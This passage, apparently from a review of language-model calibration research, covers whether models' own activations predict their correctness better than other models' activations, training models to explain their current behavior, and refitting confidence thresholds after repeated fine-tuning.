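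Across all questions, a model's own activations had no consistent advantage. Ashuach and colleagues suspected that agreement between models masked an advantage. Any two of their models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics problems, so a signal that predicts one model's success also predicts the other's. They then tested the same probes only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong, which is much like using a contrast set between different models.

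On these questions, the model's own activations gave better predictions for all three models on all three factual datasets (TriviaQA, HotpotQA and Mintaka), but they gave no advantage in mathematics. One of the two mathematics datasets had only 142 to 216 such questions per pair of models, but the other had at least 2,500, so a lack of data is unlikely to explain the result.

The factual advantage is statistically solid but small. Ashuach and colleagues report that it closes about 5% of the gap between the other model's AUROC and a perfect score of 1. In a version that also included Qwen3-32B, the gain in AUROC on TriviaQA was between 0.015 and 0.034. The published gains and percentages imply AUROCs of only about 0.5 to 0.6 on these questions, not far above chance. Kadavath and colleagues had found a similarly small advantage.

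The advantage appeared about a quarter to two-fifths of the way through the layers and tended to grow in later layers. Ashuach and colleagues think it reflects whether the model retrieves a fact from memory, which differs between models. The difficulty of a mathematics problem may depend more on its structure, which any model can read from the question.

Even for facts, much of the information a probe uses is in the question itself. When Ashuach and colleagues replaced each question with a list of its names and nouns, the probes kept 54% to 75% of their above-chance performance on the factual datasets. On GSM1K, a set of grade-school word problems, the probes' performance fell to chance.

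### Updating the labels or the training

A model trained on labels from an earlier version of itself can still learn to describe its current behavior. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to explain how its answer would change if part of the prompt, such as a hint, were removed. The labels described the original model's behavior, but the model's behavior shifted somewhat during training. On questions where the old and new behavior called for different explanations, the model's explanation matched its new behavior in 79%, 82% and 63% of cases on three tasks.

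This happened only when a penalty kept the model's behavior close to the original. Without the penalty, the explanations fitted the old behavior better. Kapoor and colleagues used a similar penalty in calibration tuning, but nobody has shown that it has this effect on confidence. The model here changed while it was learning to explain itself, whereas in the checkpoint study Wang and colleagues attached a finished adapter to a model that had changed separately.

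A more certain remedy is to grade some new answers after each update. *Continual Calibration* (2026) studies models that are fine-tuned repeatedly and give prediction sets, which are lists of possible answers built to contain the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90% of the time. After further fine-tuning, the sets can start to contain the right answer less often before accuracy falls, so a developer who tracks only accuracy would miss the problem. The paper recommends keeping a small set of labeled examples for each task and using it to refit the confidence thresholds after every update.

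Refitting can't restore a model's ability to tell which of its facts have changed, as the fitted curve for self-consistency showed. Restoring it would take new confidence training on enough graded answers from the updated model.
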